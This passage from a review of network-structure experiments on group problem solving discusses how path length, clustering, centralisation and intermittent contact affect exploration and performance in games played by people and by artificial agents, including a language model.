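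The table shows each slope and the gap it implies between the extreme networks. The size of the human slope cannot be compared with the sizes of the others, because people played on different maps.

| Players | Slope per step of path length | Implied gap, points | p, by game | p, by averages | Copying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −4.65 | 7.8 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 54% |
| Language model, default start | −0.41 | 0.7 | 0.619 | 0.260 | 77% |
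| Language model, random start | −1.37 | 2.3 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 86% |
| Expected-improvement agent | −1.26 | 2.1 | 0.005 | < 0.001 | 75% |
| Upper-confidence agent | −0.99 | 1.7 | 0.026 | < 0.001 | 74% |

Averaging makes the p-values smaller for the two statistical agents but larger for people. All eight networks played the same maps, so an easy map raises all eight scores equally and its effect cancels when the averages are compared, whereas the test by game treats that variation as noise. There are 24 averages for the artificial players, one for each network at each level of difficulty, but they come from only eight networks, so the smallest p-values in the table are somewhat too low by the standard that He and colleagues apply to people.

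With the language model, the efficiency effect was significant only when the first guesses were random, but this does not quite establish that the random start produced the effect. The two slopes differ by 0.96. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.94 when calculated by game or 0.52 when calculated by averages, so it is not significant at the 5 per cent level either way. The extra sentence did clearly improve the scores, by 9.4 points per player per round, which is several times the gap between the best and worst networks.

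All the artificial players copied more than people did and lost almost all their diversity. By the last round, two players' choices were on average 2 or 3 grid units apart, compared with 10 for people. None of these groups did better in inefficient networks, as they should have if restraint in copying were all that kept efficient networks ahead. Harder maps did not make inefficient networks do relatively better for any of the four kinds of artificial player either.

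This weakens the copying explanation, though the artificial players differ from Lazer and Friedman's agents in other ways. The artificial players can jump anywhere on the map and use the whole record of earlier scores. The language model's instructions also state that the highest peak is worth exactly 100, so a copy of the model on a peak of 80 has information that a better one exists. Neither Lazer and Friedman's agents nor the students on the needle curve had information about how good a solution could be.

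People who copied more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was close to 0.9 for the statistical agents but only 0.42 for the language model with a random start and 0.25 with the default start. He and colleagues interpret the language model's weaker correlations as a sign that it followed its neighbours' positions with little regard for how much those positions yielded. They tested one model with one set of instructions, and more capable models now exist, so the results may not generalise.

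In the final round, the efficiency effect disappeared for every kind of artificial player. The slopes were all within 0.3 points of zero, and none was close to significant. He and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, because by then the players had gathered in one region and earned nearly the same whatever their network. This explanation is convincing for the statistical agents, which ended on 97 to 100 points.

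This is less true of the language model, whose groups often gathered in the wrong place. Even with a random start, 24 to 38 per cent of them never found a spot worth 99 points, depending on the difficulty of the map. With the default start, 46 to 75 per cent never did. These groups had room to do better, and Lazer and Friedman's theory predicts that long routes would have helped them, but their final scores show no such benefit. Short routes brought good spots to the group a few rounds earlier, which raised total earnings but did not lead it to a better final spot.

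## Investigating a fictional attack (2015)

In the number-guessing and oil-search games, players found out how good a solution was as soon as they tried it. But detectives and market analysts usually have to collect facts and form a theory that fits them, and they may wait a long time to learn whether it is right. Shore and colleagues designed an experiment around this kind of work. Groups of 16 people had 25 minutes to figure out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target would be, and where and when it would happen.

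The researchers adapted software that the US Department of Defense had developed for experiments on information sharing. Each person started with two clues and could search for more by keyword once a minute. A problem had between 69 and 83 clues, some of them useless or misleading, and each clue related to only one of the four questions. Answering a question took 5.3 clues on average, so answering all four took about 21. People typically found about 17 by searching, so they depended on clues from others.

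Participants could send a clue to any of their neighbours, with a note. They could also enter a theory for each question and look up their neighbours' theories as often as they liked. They earned 15 cents for each minute that a correct answer was entered, up to 60 cents a minute for all four questions. A wrong answer cost nothing, as Shore and colleagues explain in the working paper, and the software periodically reminded participants to enter their answers. Nobody was paid for helping, but when participants passed on a clue, they sent it to all their neighbours 93 per cent of the time.

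Players did not learn during the game whether an answer was correct, whereas the agents in Lazer and Friedman's simulation see their neighbours' scores. Players could see what their neighbours believed, but had little to judge those beliefs by except the clues the neighbours had sent and how many of them agreed.

The results cover 51 runs with 352 people, recruited through the subject pool of a large university in the north-eastern United States. Each run had 16 people, for a total of 816 person-rounds, and each person could take part in up to three runs. Everyone in a run had played the same number of times before, so no network could benefit from having more experienced players in a given run.

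### Cliques, shortcuts and a ring

The researchers picked one of four networks at random before each run. The caveman network has four cliques of four people, joined in a circle by single links. Within a clique, everyone is linked to everyone else. The hierarchy has the same four cliques, but one is in the middle, with a single link to each of the others. To make the rewired caveman, the researchers removed some links from the caveman network and added shortcuts across it, which produced a small-world network. The last network is a plain ring.

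| Network | Links | Average path length | Clustering | Runs | Times each clue was found | Different theories | Group pay, cents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveman | 28 | 2.6 | 0.67 | 17 | 4.00 | 35.1 | 392 |
| Hierarchy | 27 | 3.0 | 0.73 | 11 | 4.12 | 35.5 | 366 |
| Rewired caveman | 29 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 14 | 4.20 | 41.2 | 356 |
| Ring | 16 | 4.3 | 0 | 9 | 4.76 | 41.3 | 326 |

The three right-hand columns are regression estimates for first-time players working on the first of three sets of clues. Shore and colleagues give slightly lower path lengths (2.47, 2.81, 1.99 and 4) because their averages include each person's distance of zero to themselves.

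Comparing the caveman and rewired caveman networks is the best test of clustering because the two have almost the same number of links. But the rewired network also has shorter paths, so clustering is not the only difference. The ring differs from the other networks in nearly every way, including the number of neighbours.

### Searching for facts and searching for theories

Shore and colleagues argue that problem solving involves two kinds of exploration. People explore the information space when they look for facts the group does not have, and they explore the solution space when they come up with new theories about what the facts mean. Market analysts do both when they collect figures on unemployment, growth and credit and then decide what the figures imply. Before the financial crisis of 2008, analysts had plenty of data on American mortgages but shared the view that the level of borrowing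 was sustainable.

The researchers expected clustering to help people gather facts but hinder their search for theories, in both cases because members of a cluster know what the others have. Someone who knows that a colleague has already looked up the embassies will look up something else, but someone who sees that three colleagues all suspect the same embassy may stop considering other targets. The first expectation drew on experiments with coordination puzzles such as graph colouring, and the second on work like Lazer and Friedman's.

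The results broadly followed this pattern. People in the rewired caveman network found each clue 5 per cent more often than people in the caveman network (p = 0.017), so more of their searches repeated someone else's work. They also entered 17.5 per cent more distinct theories (p = 0.013). People in the ring duplicated even more work and entered about as many distinct theories as those in the rewired caveman network. The hierarchy did not differ significantly from the caveman network on either measure.

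The theory counts are the better evidence that clustering matters separately from path length. The ring's average path is twice as long as the rewired caveman's, yet groups in both networks entered about 41 theories, while groups in the two clustered networks entered about 35. If slow communication kept theories diverse, groups in the ring should have entered clearly more theories than groups in the rewired caveman.

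The caveman network had only a small advantage in finding facts. Its 16 people together made about 267 finds and found each clue four times on average, so they uncovered about 67 different clues, compared with 65 or 66 in each of the other networks. All the groups found most of the clues, so further searching added mostly duplicates. People in the ring made 17 per cent more finds than people in the caveman network, which accounts for nearly all of the ring's higher duplication.

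The software may also account for some of the coordination. It never returned a clue that the searcher already had, so anyone who received a clue from a neighbour could not also find it by searching. If people share every clue with their neighbours immediately, a clue can be found at most four times in the caveman network, once in each clique. In the ring, it can be found up to eight times, by every second person, because none of them are linked to each other. Clustering would therefore reduce duplication even if people chose their keywords without considering what their neighbours were doing.

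### Did clustered groups copy more?

Shore and colleagues counted a theory as copied if someone looked at a neighbour's answers and then entered one of them at the next opportunity, within ten minutes. People whose neighbours were linked to each other copied more (p = 0.048), as did people with more neighbours (p = 0.031). Among those who copied at all, people whose neighbours were linked were also more likely to copy a wrong theory (p = 0.035), but the number of neighbours made no difference.

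In an interview for Boston University's *Collaboration Has Its Limits*, Shore attributed the copying to what psychologists call social proof: "Everyone thinks this, so it must be true." This reasoning is especially unreliable in clusters, because when three neighbours in a clique name the same target, two of them may have copied the third. Two neighbours in the ring who name the same target are fairly likely to have reached it separately, since they are not linked to each other.

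Comparing whole groups gives this explanation less support. People copied about 21 times per run in the caveman network, 18 times in both the hierarchy and the rewired caveman, and 13 times in the ring, and none of the other three differed significantly from the caveman. The researchers acknowledge that the individual results are only correlations, because what happens to a person depends on the rest of the network as well as on the links nearby. Their measure of copying also counts people who saw a neighbour's answer and then worked it out for themselves, which should happen more in a cluster, where everyone has the same clues.

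Some people may have entered few theories because they found the right answer early, not because they stopped thinking. The caveman groups earned the most, so this may account for some of the gap in theories. It less easily explains why people in clusters copied more wrong theories.

### Which groups earned the most

The caveman groups did best overall, followed by the hierarchy, the rewired caveman and the ring. Shore and colleagues conclude that clustering improved group performance. So in this game, whatever the clustered groups lost by considering fewer theories did not outweigh their other gains.

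The ranking is not very secure. The caveman network earned significantly more than the ring (p = 0.002), but its lead over the rewired caveman is borderline (p = 0.046). Multiplying that value by three, to correct for comparing the caveman with three other networks, raises it to 0.14. The hierarchy, the most clustered network, did not differ significantly from either the caveman or the rewired caveman. The analysis also treats the 51 runs as independent, although the average person took part in 2.3 of them.

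The ring's poor result may have more to do with its few links than with its lack of clusters. Each additional neighbour was associated with 1.4 cents more pay per person per minute. People in the ring have 1.5 fewer neighbours than people in the caveman network. For a group of 16, this would come to about 35 cents a minute, or half the gap between the two networks. Clustering around a person had no significant relation to that person's pay.

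All of these differences are small compared with the effect of practice. A group earned 118 cents a minute more when it played for the second time, almost twice the gap between the best and worst networks.

Members of a group who work together should tend to succeed or fail together, but in the rewired caveman groups the correlation between members' earnings was zero. Members of these groups had the shortest routes to one another, but short routes help only if people pass information on, and these groups shared the fewest clues. Shore and colleagues suggest that people in this network were more on their own than people in the others.

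One practical suggestion is to share facts within clusters and keep theories private until later. The researchers point out that this is difficult because people need some theory to know which facts to look for. A team developing a protective coating for electronics, for example, would not look up the sugar content of fruit. The experiment also did not test the suggestion, since clues and theories travelled over the same links in every run.

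A later simulation gives it some indirect support. Akçakır and colleagues let agents either copy a neighbour's solution or collaborate by asking what improvements the neighbour could see to their current one. Collaborating resembles passing on clues, because an agent gets new information without abandoning its own search. Agents in well-connected networks could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

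### Clustering as an explanation of the oil search

Shore and colleagues also used clustering to reinterpret the conflict between Lazer and Friedman's simulation and Mason and Watts's oil-search experiment. The two studies disagree about the effect of path length, but in both, more clustering went with less exploration and worse results. In the simulation, the complete network, which has the most clustering possible, did worse than the line, which has none. In the oil search, the inefficient networks were the ones with tight clusters.

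The proposed mechanism is complex contagion, Damon Centola and Michael Macy's term for behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. Trying a new solution is risky, so a person may prefer one that several neighbours have already adopted. Neighbours are more likely to agree when they are linked to each other, so such a solution would easily take over a cluster, and its members would stop looking for alternatives.

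The mechanism in this reading cannot be at work in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, because agents there copy a single neighbour who is doing better straight away, however many others agree. The complete network's clustering is only a side effect of linking everyone to everyone. The reading is attractive because one rule fits two results that otherwise seem contradictory, but the rule does not explain both.

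The human evidence is mixed too. In the oil search, players who had not yet heard of the main peak explored at nearly the same rate on all eight networks, whereas complex contagion should have made players in clusters explore noticeably less. In the number-guessing study, the small-world network had the least clustering and did best on the curve with three peaks, as the rule predicts. But the complete network came second on that curve, ahead of two networks with about a third of its clustering.

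*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* offers a rival explanation, based on how people copy. Inefficient networks did better when simulated individuals copied their best-performing contact, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, but efficient networks did better when individuals followed the majority, including on the landscape from the oil search. This explanation is hard to apply to the human players, because they could see their neighbours' points and increasingly copied the most successful neighbour in later rounds. Since path length and clustering varied together in the oil search, the theory counts in the attack game remain the best reason to think that clustering may matter.

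### A murder mystery with a false trail

Considering fewer theories did little visible harm to the clustered groups in the attack game. Two of the same researchers later designed a game in which settling on a theory too early would hurt performance. In *Network Centralization and Collective Adaptability to a Shifting Environment*, Bernstein, Shore and Jang (2023) gave 1,620 people a murder mystery to solve in groups of nine. The details below come from an earlier version of the paper, *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems* (Shore, Bernstein and Jang, 2019).

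Each game lasted 15 minutes. It opened with the news that the victim had died after dining at a café. The first clues people could find pointed to another diner, who had a motive but was innocent. After five minutes, a message to everyone made new clues available that were enough to identify the real murderer. After ten minutes, another message gave everyone a clue that plainly ruled out the false suspect. Between the two messages, most people named the false suspect and fewer than one in ten had the right answer.

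The researchers tested whether centralised networks, in which most communication passes through one person or a few, would help groups change their minds. The most centralised is the hub-and-spoke network, where one person is linked to each of the other eight, who have no links to one another. The core-periphery network has a core of three people linked to one another, and six people at the edge who are linked only to the core. The researchers compared these with a complete network and a locally clustered one made of three connected cliques of three.

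They also ran two versions of the core-periphery network with one-way links. In the outward version, people at the edge could see the core's messages and answers, but the core could see little of theirs. The inward version reversed this. Each of these six networks had 30 groups.

Nobody actually played in the seventh "network", which consisted of people with no contact. The researchers instead assembled 90 artificial groups by drawing repeatedly from the people in the inward version who could not see anyone else. There were only 90 such people, three in each of 30 games. Treating the artificial groups as separate observations makes comparisons with isolated people look more precise than they are.

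| Network | Correct at the end, mean of nine | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-and-spoke | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Core-periphery, two-way | 4.4 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Core-periphery, inward | 4.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Complete | 3.5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Locally clustered | 3.2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| No contact | 3.2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Core-periphery, outward | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The complete network had the most extreme results. In at least half of its groups, no more than one person finished with the right answer, while in others nearly everybody did. This spread implies a correlation of about 0.54 between members of the same group, so by the formula for correlated observations, nine people in a complete network count as fewer than two independent observations. In the hub-and-spoke network the correlation was about 0.28.

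The hub-and-spoke groups did better mainly by avoiding the worst failures. When each network's groups are ranked from worst to best, the group a quarter of the way up had about 2.4 people correct in the hub-and-spoke network and 0.9 in the complete network. Three-quarters of the way up, the two networks were almost level, at 6.5 and 6.6. Shore and colleagues describe this as keeping the benefit of learning from others while avoiding herding.

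The hub-and-spoke network clearly scored higher on average than the locally clustered network and people with no contact. Its lead over the complete network was just short of statistical significance (p of about 0.07), but was significant (p of about 0.04) without the games in which somebody dropped out. When the researchers tested their statistical method on simulated data, it missed a real difference of roughly this size about four times in five. The borderline result is therefore unsurprising, but experiments with so little power also tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

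### How people at the edge escaped the wrong answer

Suppose all nine people have named the false suspect, and one of them finds a clue that points to someone else. That person can see eight people who disagree if the network is complete, but only one if they are at the edge of the hub-and-spoke network.

People whose eight neighbours all held the same answer agreed with them 85 to 100 per cent of the time. People at the edge of the network who had only one neighbour agreed with that neighbour about 55 per cent of the time, so they were under less pressure to give up a different answer, whether it was right or wrong.

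The person at the centre of a hub-and-spoke group could see eight answers from people who had not been influencing one another directly. People in this position saw 3.1 different solutions on average, compared with 2.4 for people in the complete network. They were also especially likely to be the third person in their group to adopt the correct answer, which suggests that they changed their minds after a couple of people at the edge had done so. Once the person at the centre had the correct answer, 64 per cent of those at the edge who did not yet have it went on to adopt it, compared with 29 per cent when the person at the centre did not have it.

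Those last figures do not prove that the people at the centre persuaded anyone, because in a group of good detectives, people at both the centre and the edge will tend to be right whether or not they listen to each other. The one-way networks are a better test because the researchers controlled who could see whom.

The benefit did not appear in the outward version, where the core could influence the edge but learn little from it. Only 32 per cent of people in its core finished with the right answer, compared with 51 per cent in the two-way core-periphery network and 57 per cent at the centre of the hub-and-spoke network. Its groups had the lowest average of all, slightly below that of people with no contact. In the inward version, 49 per cent of the core got the answer right, but success spread less widely because most people at the edge could see little or nothing of the core. At the 75th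 percentile, its groups had 5 people correct, compared with 6.5 for the hub-and-spoke network.

These results fit the explanation well. People at the edge have to be separate enough to disagree, the centre has to see their answers, and they have to see the centre's. Shore and colleagues note that social media accounts often resemble the outward version, since someone with a huge following cannot pay attention to all their followers.

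The two-way core-periphery network gained less than the hub-and-spoke network. The researchers attribute this to its core, where three linked people can reinforce one another's mistakes. The hub-and-spoke network also fits this argument about clustering, because it has short routes (1.8 steps on average) and no clustering. However, it has only 8 links, compared with 36 in the complete network, so the number of links could explain part of the difference.

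Cliques did well in the attack game and badly in the murder mystery, probably because the attack game required people to assemble about 21 scattered clues, which is easier when everyone in the group shares everything. In the murder mystery, everyone received the decisive clue at the ten-minute mark, and the hard part was giving up an answer that their neighbours still held. The results are consistent with clustering helping groups gather facts but hindering their search for theories, although the two games also differ in length, group size and participants.

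The murder mystery depended little on people combining their knowledge, and a task that required this might favour a different network. *Shared language in the team network-performance association* (Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt, 2023) describes the usual argument against centralised teams, which is that they limit the transfer of knowledge and so make it harder for members to find productive combinations of what they know.

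The researchers also chose the person at the centre at random, so nobody had a reputation to protect or a reason to defer. In a real organisation, people often reach the centre through experience or status, so they may be more attached to their own theories, and the people at the edge may be reluctant to contradict them.

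## Combining ingredients for a cure (2016)

Many inventions join things that people developed separately, as a wheelbarrow joins a lever to a wheel. In the number-guessing and oil-search games, by contrast, a group needed only one good answer, which a lucky player could find in one try. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, built a game around inventions that join separate discoveries. Players mixed ingredients into a remedy for a virtual virus, and the best remedies combined the results of two lines of discovery. Only groups that had worked in separate pairs, with occasional visits between pairs, produced one of these best remedies.

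### Two lines that have to meet

Each player starts with six ingredients and mixes three at a time. The same ingredient can go in more than once, so there are 56 possible mixes. The software secretly divides the ingredients into two types, each with one ingredient worth 6 points, one worth 8 and one worth 10. A mix of ingredients worth S1, S2 and S3 scores

(1 + 0.5α)(S1 + S2 + S3) / β

where α is 0, 1 or 2 for a mix of one, two or three different ingredients, and β is the number of types in the mix. The three different ingredients of one type score 2 × 24 = 48 together, the maximum at this stage. Swapping one of them for its equal from the other type halves the score to 24. The landscape therefore starts with two equally high peaks, one for each type.

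Whoever makes one of the two 48-point mixes receives a new ingredient, A1 or B1. The best mix containing A1 yields A2, and the best mix containing A2 yields A3. The B line works the same way. After the third level, neither line can advance without the other. The best mix containing A3 must also contain B3 and yields A4, while the best mix containing B3 must also contain A3 and yields B4. The lines must be combined again at the sixth level.

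Derex and Boyd told the players only that new ingredients were generally better than the original ones and that their pay depended on their total score.

### One group of six or three pairs

The players were 144 students in Montpellier, in 24 groups of six. Each player had 72 trials of 25 seconds.

Twelve groups were fully connected. After every trial, each player saw what the other five had mixed, what it scored and any new ingredient it produced. Players could also look up the recipe for any new ingredient the others had found.

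The other twelve groups were partly connected. Each consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's work. In the second half of the game, players visited another pair one at a time. Each player made one visit of three trials, then returned to their own pair for three trials before the next visit began. Each pair received two visitors.

The two arrangements differed in the number of neighbours as well as in separation. Players in fully connected groups had five neighbours throughout, while players in pairs usually had one. The pairs also worked apart first and met later, so the experiment does not show whether the division into subgroups or the timing of contact mattered more. A route-planning experiment published in 2018 separated people for periods of time instead of dividing them into subgroups.

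### Which groups combined the lines

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered A3 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Discovered B3 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Discovered both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Went on to a fourth-level ingredient | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 (58%) |

With only 12 groups in each arrangement, the percentages are rough. Seven out of 12 is compatible with a true rate between about 28 and 85 per cent, and none out of 12 is compatible with a rate of up to about 26 per cent. But if the arrangement made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about once in 200 experiments (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.005).

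The counts also suggest that in the fully connected groups, progress on either line hindered progress on the other. If finding A3 had not affected the chance of finding B3, about two of the 12 groups should have found both, and there would have been a 3 per cent chance that none did.

The scores over time followed the pattern in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. The fully connected groups led in the first half, and on average they made their best remedy after 35 of the 72 trials. The partly connected groups overtook them once the visits began.

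Derex and Boyd conclude that the fully connected groups lost their diversity of solutions early. They infer this from the lines each group followed and where its progress stopped, not from a count of the different remedies in each trial.

### How copying removed a line

The scoring rules show why a fully connected group would drop one of the lines. Suppose one player finds the 48-point mix that gives A1, and another is close to finding B1, with a mix worth 42. Everyone sees the recipe for A1. Any mix containing A1 earns a bonus of 90 per cent of the best earlier score, here 43 points, so even the worst such mix scores about 63. The player near B1 can score at most 48 by continuing, so does better by switching to A1.

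The students did switch. In almost 70 per cent of cases, they adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery.

Once everybody is using A1, nobody is looking for B1. Each further step along the A line widens the gap between what people earn by staying on it and what they would earn by looking for B1, because mixes with A2 earn a bonus based on the best A1 score, and mixes with A3 earn one based on the best A2 score. When the group can find no more improvements with A3, it needs B3. To get it, somebody would have to go back to the original ingredients and work up through B1 and B2, earning much less than the others while doing so.

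A pair can lose a line in the same way, but another pair may still have it. In one group that Derex and Boyd describe, one pair followed the B line while the other two followed the A line. A visitor brought A1 to the B pair. Later, a member of the B pair visited an A pair, after which the B pair reached A3 and that A pair reached B3. Both pairs then made A4 independently. The first contact between the two A pairs gave neither anything new, because they had made the same discoveries.

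Five partly connected groups failed to combine the lines. In three of them, all three pairs had followed the same line, so their visitors had nothing new to offer. That is about the number expected by chance, since if each pair is equally likely to take either line, all three will take the same one in a quarter of groups, or three out of 12. If the six people were divided into two trios instead, the chance of both taking the same line would be a half.

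In the other two groups, the pairs started on different lines, but once in contact they saw that one line was further ahead. The pairs that were behind switched to it, so each group ended up on a single local peak. Derex and Boyd infer that separation helps only if subgroups make discoveries faster than discoveries spread between them.

### How much the task decided

Derex and Boyd built the game so that success requires recombination, the joining of discoveries from different lines. A group that loses the B line cannot make a fourth-level ingredient, however good its players are. The contrast between 58 per cent and zero therefore measures how often groups kept both lines, and it would not apply to a problem that one line can solve. Up to the third level, separation made little difference to whether a group succeeded. All 12 partly connected groups reached either A3 or B3, as did 10 of the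 12 fully connected ones.

The players chose how much to copy, though. Six people who knew that the lines had to be combined could have divided the work and used the complete network to exchange recipes. The experiment shows that people who do not know this can copy one another so readily that they lose a line they will later need. This finding about behaviour supports the copying rule in Lazer and Friedman's simulation better than the oil search did.

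Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict with the oil-search results to the structure of the problem. Oil-search players could reach every spot on the map from every other, so a group stuck on a low peak could escape with one lucky guess. In the remedy game, a player cannot make the best mixes until the earlier discoveries have been made, and jumping back to the other line loses points. This explanation is convincing but may be incomplete, because the games also differed in how eagerly people copied, and no experiment has varied problem structure and copying separately.

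An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that a need for recombination is not enough to make separation beneficial. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had students at Arizona State University combine raw materials into tools and use the tools to build a virtual totem pole. Ten groups of six were fully connected. In another ten, people worked in pairs that the software reshuffled every three minutes during the 45-minute game. In *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, Derex and Brand note that this task also involves recombination and discoveries that depend on earlier ones.

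The fully connected players averaged 1,461 points and those in changing pairs 1,275, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Everyone in the changing pairs built a totem pole, compared with 87 per cent of the fully connected players. Derex and Boyd take this as a sign that knowledge accumulates faster in partly connected groups. The evidence is weak, because only eight people failed and they could have come from as few as two groups.

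The totem game penalized exploration less than the remedy game did. Players could try as many combinations as they liked, and their final score counted only their best totem pole and the number of new items they had made. They lost no points by departing from the group's current approach, so fully connected players had less reason to abandon an unfinished idea. The pairs in the totem game also never had a long period apart in which to develop different approaches. Either difference could explain why separation did not raise scores.

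### What small groups forget

In the remedy game, a player who saw a neighbour's recipe could repeat it perfectly. Derex and Boyd warn that knowledge is harder to pass on outside the laboratory, and that small, isolated groups are more likely to lose it. They expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best, because it balances the loss of knowledge against the loss of diversity.

In *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Derex and Mesoudi explain the risk to small groups with a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few match or exceed that person. If each learner has a 3 per cent chance of doing so, at least one of 100 learners will succeed 95 per cent of the time. With 20 learners this falls to 46 per cent, and with two to 6 per cent.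 A small group can therefore get steadily worse at a skill even though everyone tries to copy its most skilled member.

Experiments give this some support. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Derex, Beugin and colleagues showed groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people demonstrations of how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups' tools got worse less often and improved more often. Colin Camerer and colleagues replicated the result in 2018.

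A paper-plane experiment with 543 people gave the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had people learn from one, two or four predecessors, and flight distances improved only when there was one. Derex and Mesoudi object that participants had to spend 90 seconds on each predecessor, in random order, so they could not concentrate on the best one. This is a fair defence of Henrich's model, which assumes that learners choose whom to copy, although people in real organisations cannot always choose their teachers either.

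Derex and Mesoudi suggest that the best network may depend on what people have to learn. Sparse networks may suit solutions that are easy to copy and judge, like the recipes in the remedy game. A difficult skill may take several demonstrations and repeated attempts to learn, so a brief visit from another group might not be enough to pass it on.

### A model with both kinds of loss

Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, modelled the loss of knowledge and diversity together in an agent-based simulation of 600 people. Inventions form a branching tree, in which the first invention is A or B, A leads to AA or AB, and so on. An item's complexity is its level in the tree. In each period, each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of improving their most complex item. They then copy items from others in their subgroup, and have a 1 per cent chance of spending the next period in a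 different subgroup.

Complex items are harder to copy. Each level of complexity adds a 20 per cent chance of error, so a learner copies an item of complexity 5 correctly 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5) and one of complexity 10 correctly 11 per cent of the time. If one member of a subgroup of ten has an item of complexity 10, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the other nine copies it correctly in a given period. In an undivided population of 600, that chance is practically zero.

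Diversity matters because people need a minimum number of different items before they can innovate. To improve an item of complexity C, a person must know about

C^r

items. Someone who has followed a single branch to level C knows exactly C items, which is enough when r = 1. When r = 1.6, improving an item of complexity 5 takes about 13 items, so eight of them must come from other branches.

Derex and colleagues compared an undivided population with populations of 5, 10 and 60 subgroups. With r = 1, the undivided population developed the most complex items. With r = 1.3, five subgroups of 120 people each did best, and with r = 1.6, ten subgroups of 60 did. The 60 subgroups of ten people invented various simple items but could not retain complex ones. Raising the chance of a visit from 1 to 10 per cent made the ten subgroups more alike and their inventions less complex.

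The model makes the idea of an intermediate optimum precise, but the optimum depends on r, which the researchers chose rather than measured. When r = 1, dividing the group at all does harm. The best-performing subgroups were also far larger than the pairs in the remedy game, where small groups carried little risk because copying was perfect. A separate simulation, *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, also found that the outcome depends critically on how innovations pass from person to person.

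Derex and colleagues add that specialisation can also keep people different, even if they live and work together. For example, physicists' discoveries about nuclear spin in the 1940s led to magnetic resonance imaging, which led to discoveries in medicine and biology.

### Evidence since 2020

Nobody seems to have repeated the remedy experiment with new human groups. In their guide to experimental methods, Derex and Brand cite only the 2016 study for the claim that less contact can lead to more accumulation. The experiment supports only the narrower claim for which Hemmatian and colleagues cite it, that partly connected groups are better at finding innovations that combine separately developed lines of work.

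The closest large human experiment since then is *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (Marjieh, Anglada-Tort and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,931 people sang melodies. Each network had 49 positions, arranged as a lattice, a random network or seven cliques. Every position had four neighbours, but the average path length ranged from 2.84 in the random network to 5.92 in the cliques. Participants heard the five-note melodies last sung at their own position and its four neighbours, chose one and sang it back for the people who came next.

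The networks produced clearly different collections of melodies. The differences shrank when the researchers picked the melody at random instead of letting participants choose, and when they passed on the chosen melody with random errors instead of the participant's own singing. This fits the view that a network affects diversity partly through what people choose to copy. However, the experiment does not test whether separation helps groups build complex inventions, because nobody had to combine melodies from different parts of the network and the only human measure of quality was listeners' ratings of pleasantness.

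## Routes solved with constant, occasional or no contact (2018)

The remedy game could not show whether the division into pairs or the timing of contact mattered more. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, changed only the pattern of contact over time. They asked groups of three for the shortest route that visits all 25 cities on a map and returns to the start, known as the travelling salesperson problem.

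Each person drew a route on the same map in each of 17 rounds. In groups with constant contact, people saw one another's latest routes, with their lengths, in every round after the first. In groups with occasional contact, they saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and in groups with no contact they never did. The researchers chose the treatment at random.

The participants came from a university's subject pool and were anonymous to one another. There were 309 of them, according to Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*. Each solved six maps and experienced more than one treatment. A programming error made the sixth map unusable, so the analysis covered five. In each round, players had up to 50 seconds to click on the cities in order.

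Players received a fee for attending, plus 50 cents for each round in which they found the shortest possible route. They earned nothing extra for a route that was only close to the shortest. Unlike in the oil search, players who had not yet found the best solution lost no pay by trying something else, so the rules encouraged exploration in all three treatments.

### Why the map has many local peaks

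There are 24! / 2, or about 3.1 × 10^23, possible loops through 25 cities. If shorter routes sit higher on the landscape, the shortest route is the highest peak. Improving a route requires changing at least two legs (the stretches between consecutive cities) at once, because changing only one would not leave a loop through every city.

Larger changes are often necessary. In an invented example, a route runs along the top of the map and comes back along the bottom. Two cities lie between these stretches, 2 units apart, 6 units below the top one and 4 units above the bottom one. Directly above each city is another on the top stretch, and directly below each is another on the bottom stretch.

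| How the route reaches the two middle cities | Top stretch | Bottom stretch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the top | 6 + 2 + 6 = 14 | 2 | 16 |
| One from each side | 12.3 | 8.5 | 20.8 |
| Both from the bottom | 2 | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 | 12 |

Someone who visits both cities from the top would save 4 units by visiting both from the bottom. But moving just one of them makes the route almost 5 units longer, so a person who changes one city at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 16 units. A map of 25 cities has many choices like this one, and each can leave a route on a local peak.

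The landscape is still orderly enough for parts of a solution to be useful. For example, a route can be very poor on one side of the map and optimal on the other. In the number-guessing and oil-search games, solutions had no useful parts of this kind.

### The best route and the average route

Bernstein and colleagues measured the best route that any of a group's three members found and the mean quality of all 51 routes that the group drew on a map. They scored each route by the logarithm of 1 plus its excess length over the shortest possible route. The two lower rows of the table give their estimates as percentage differences in excess length plus 1, so a positive number means worse routes than with occasional contact.

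| | Constant contact | Occasional contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried, out of 51 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
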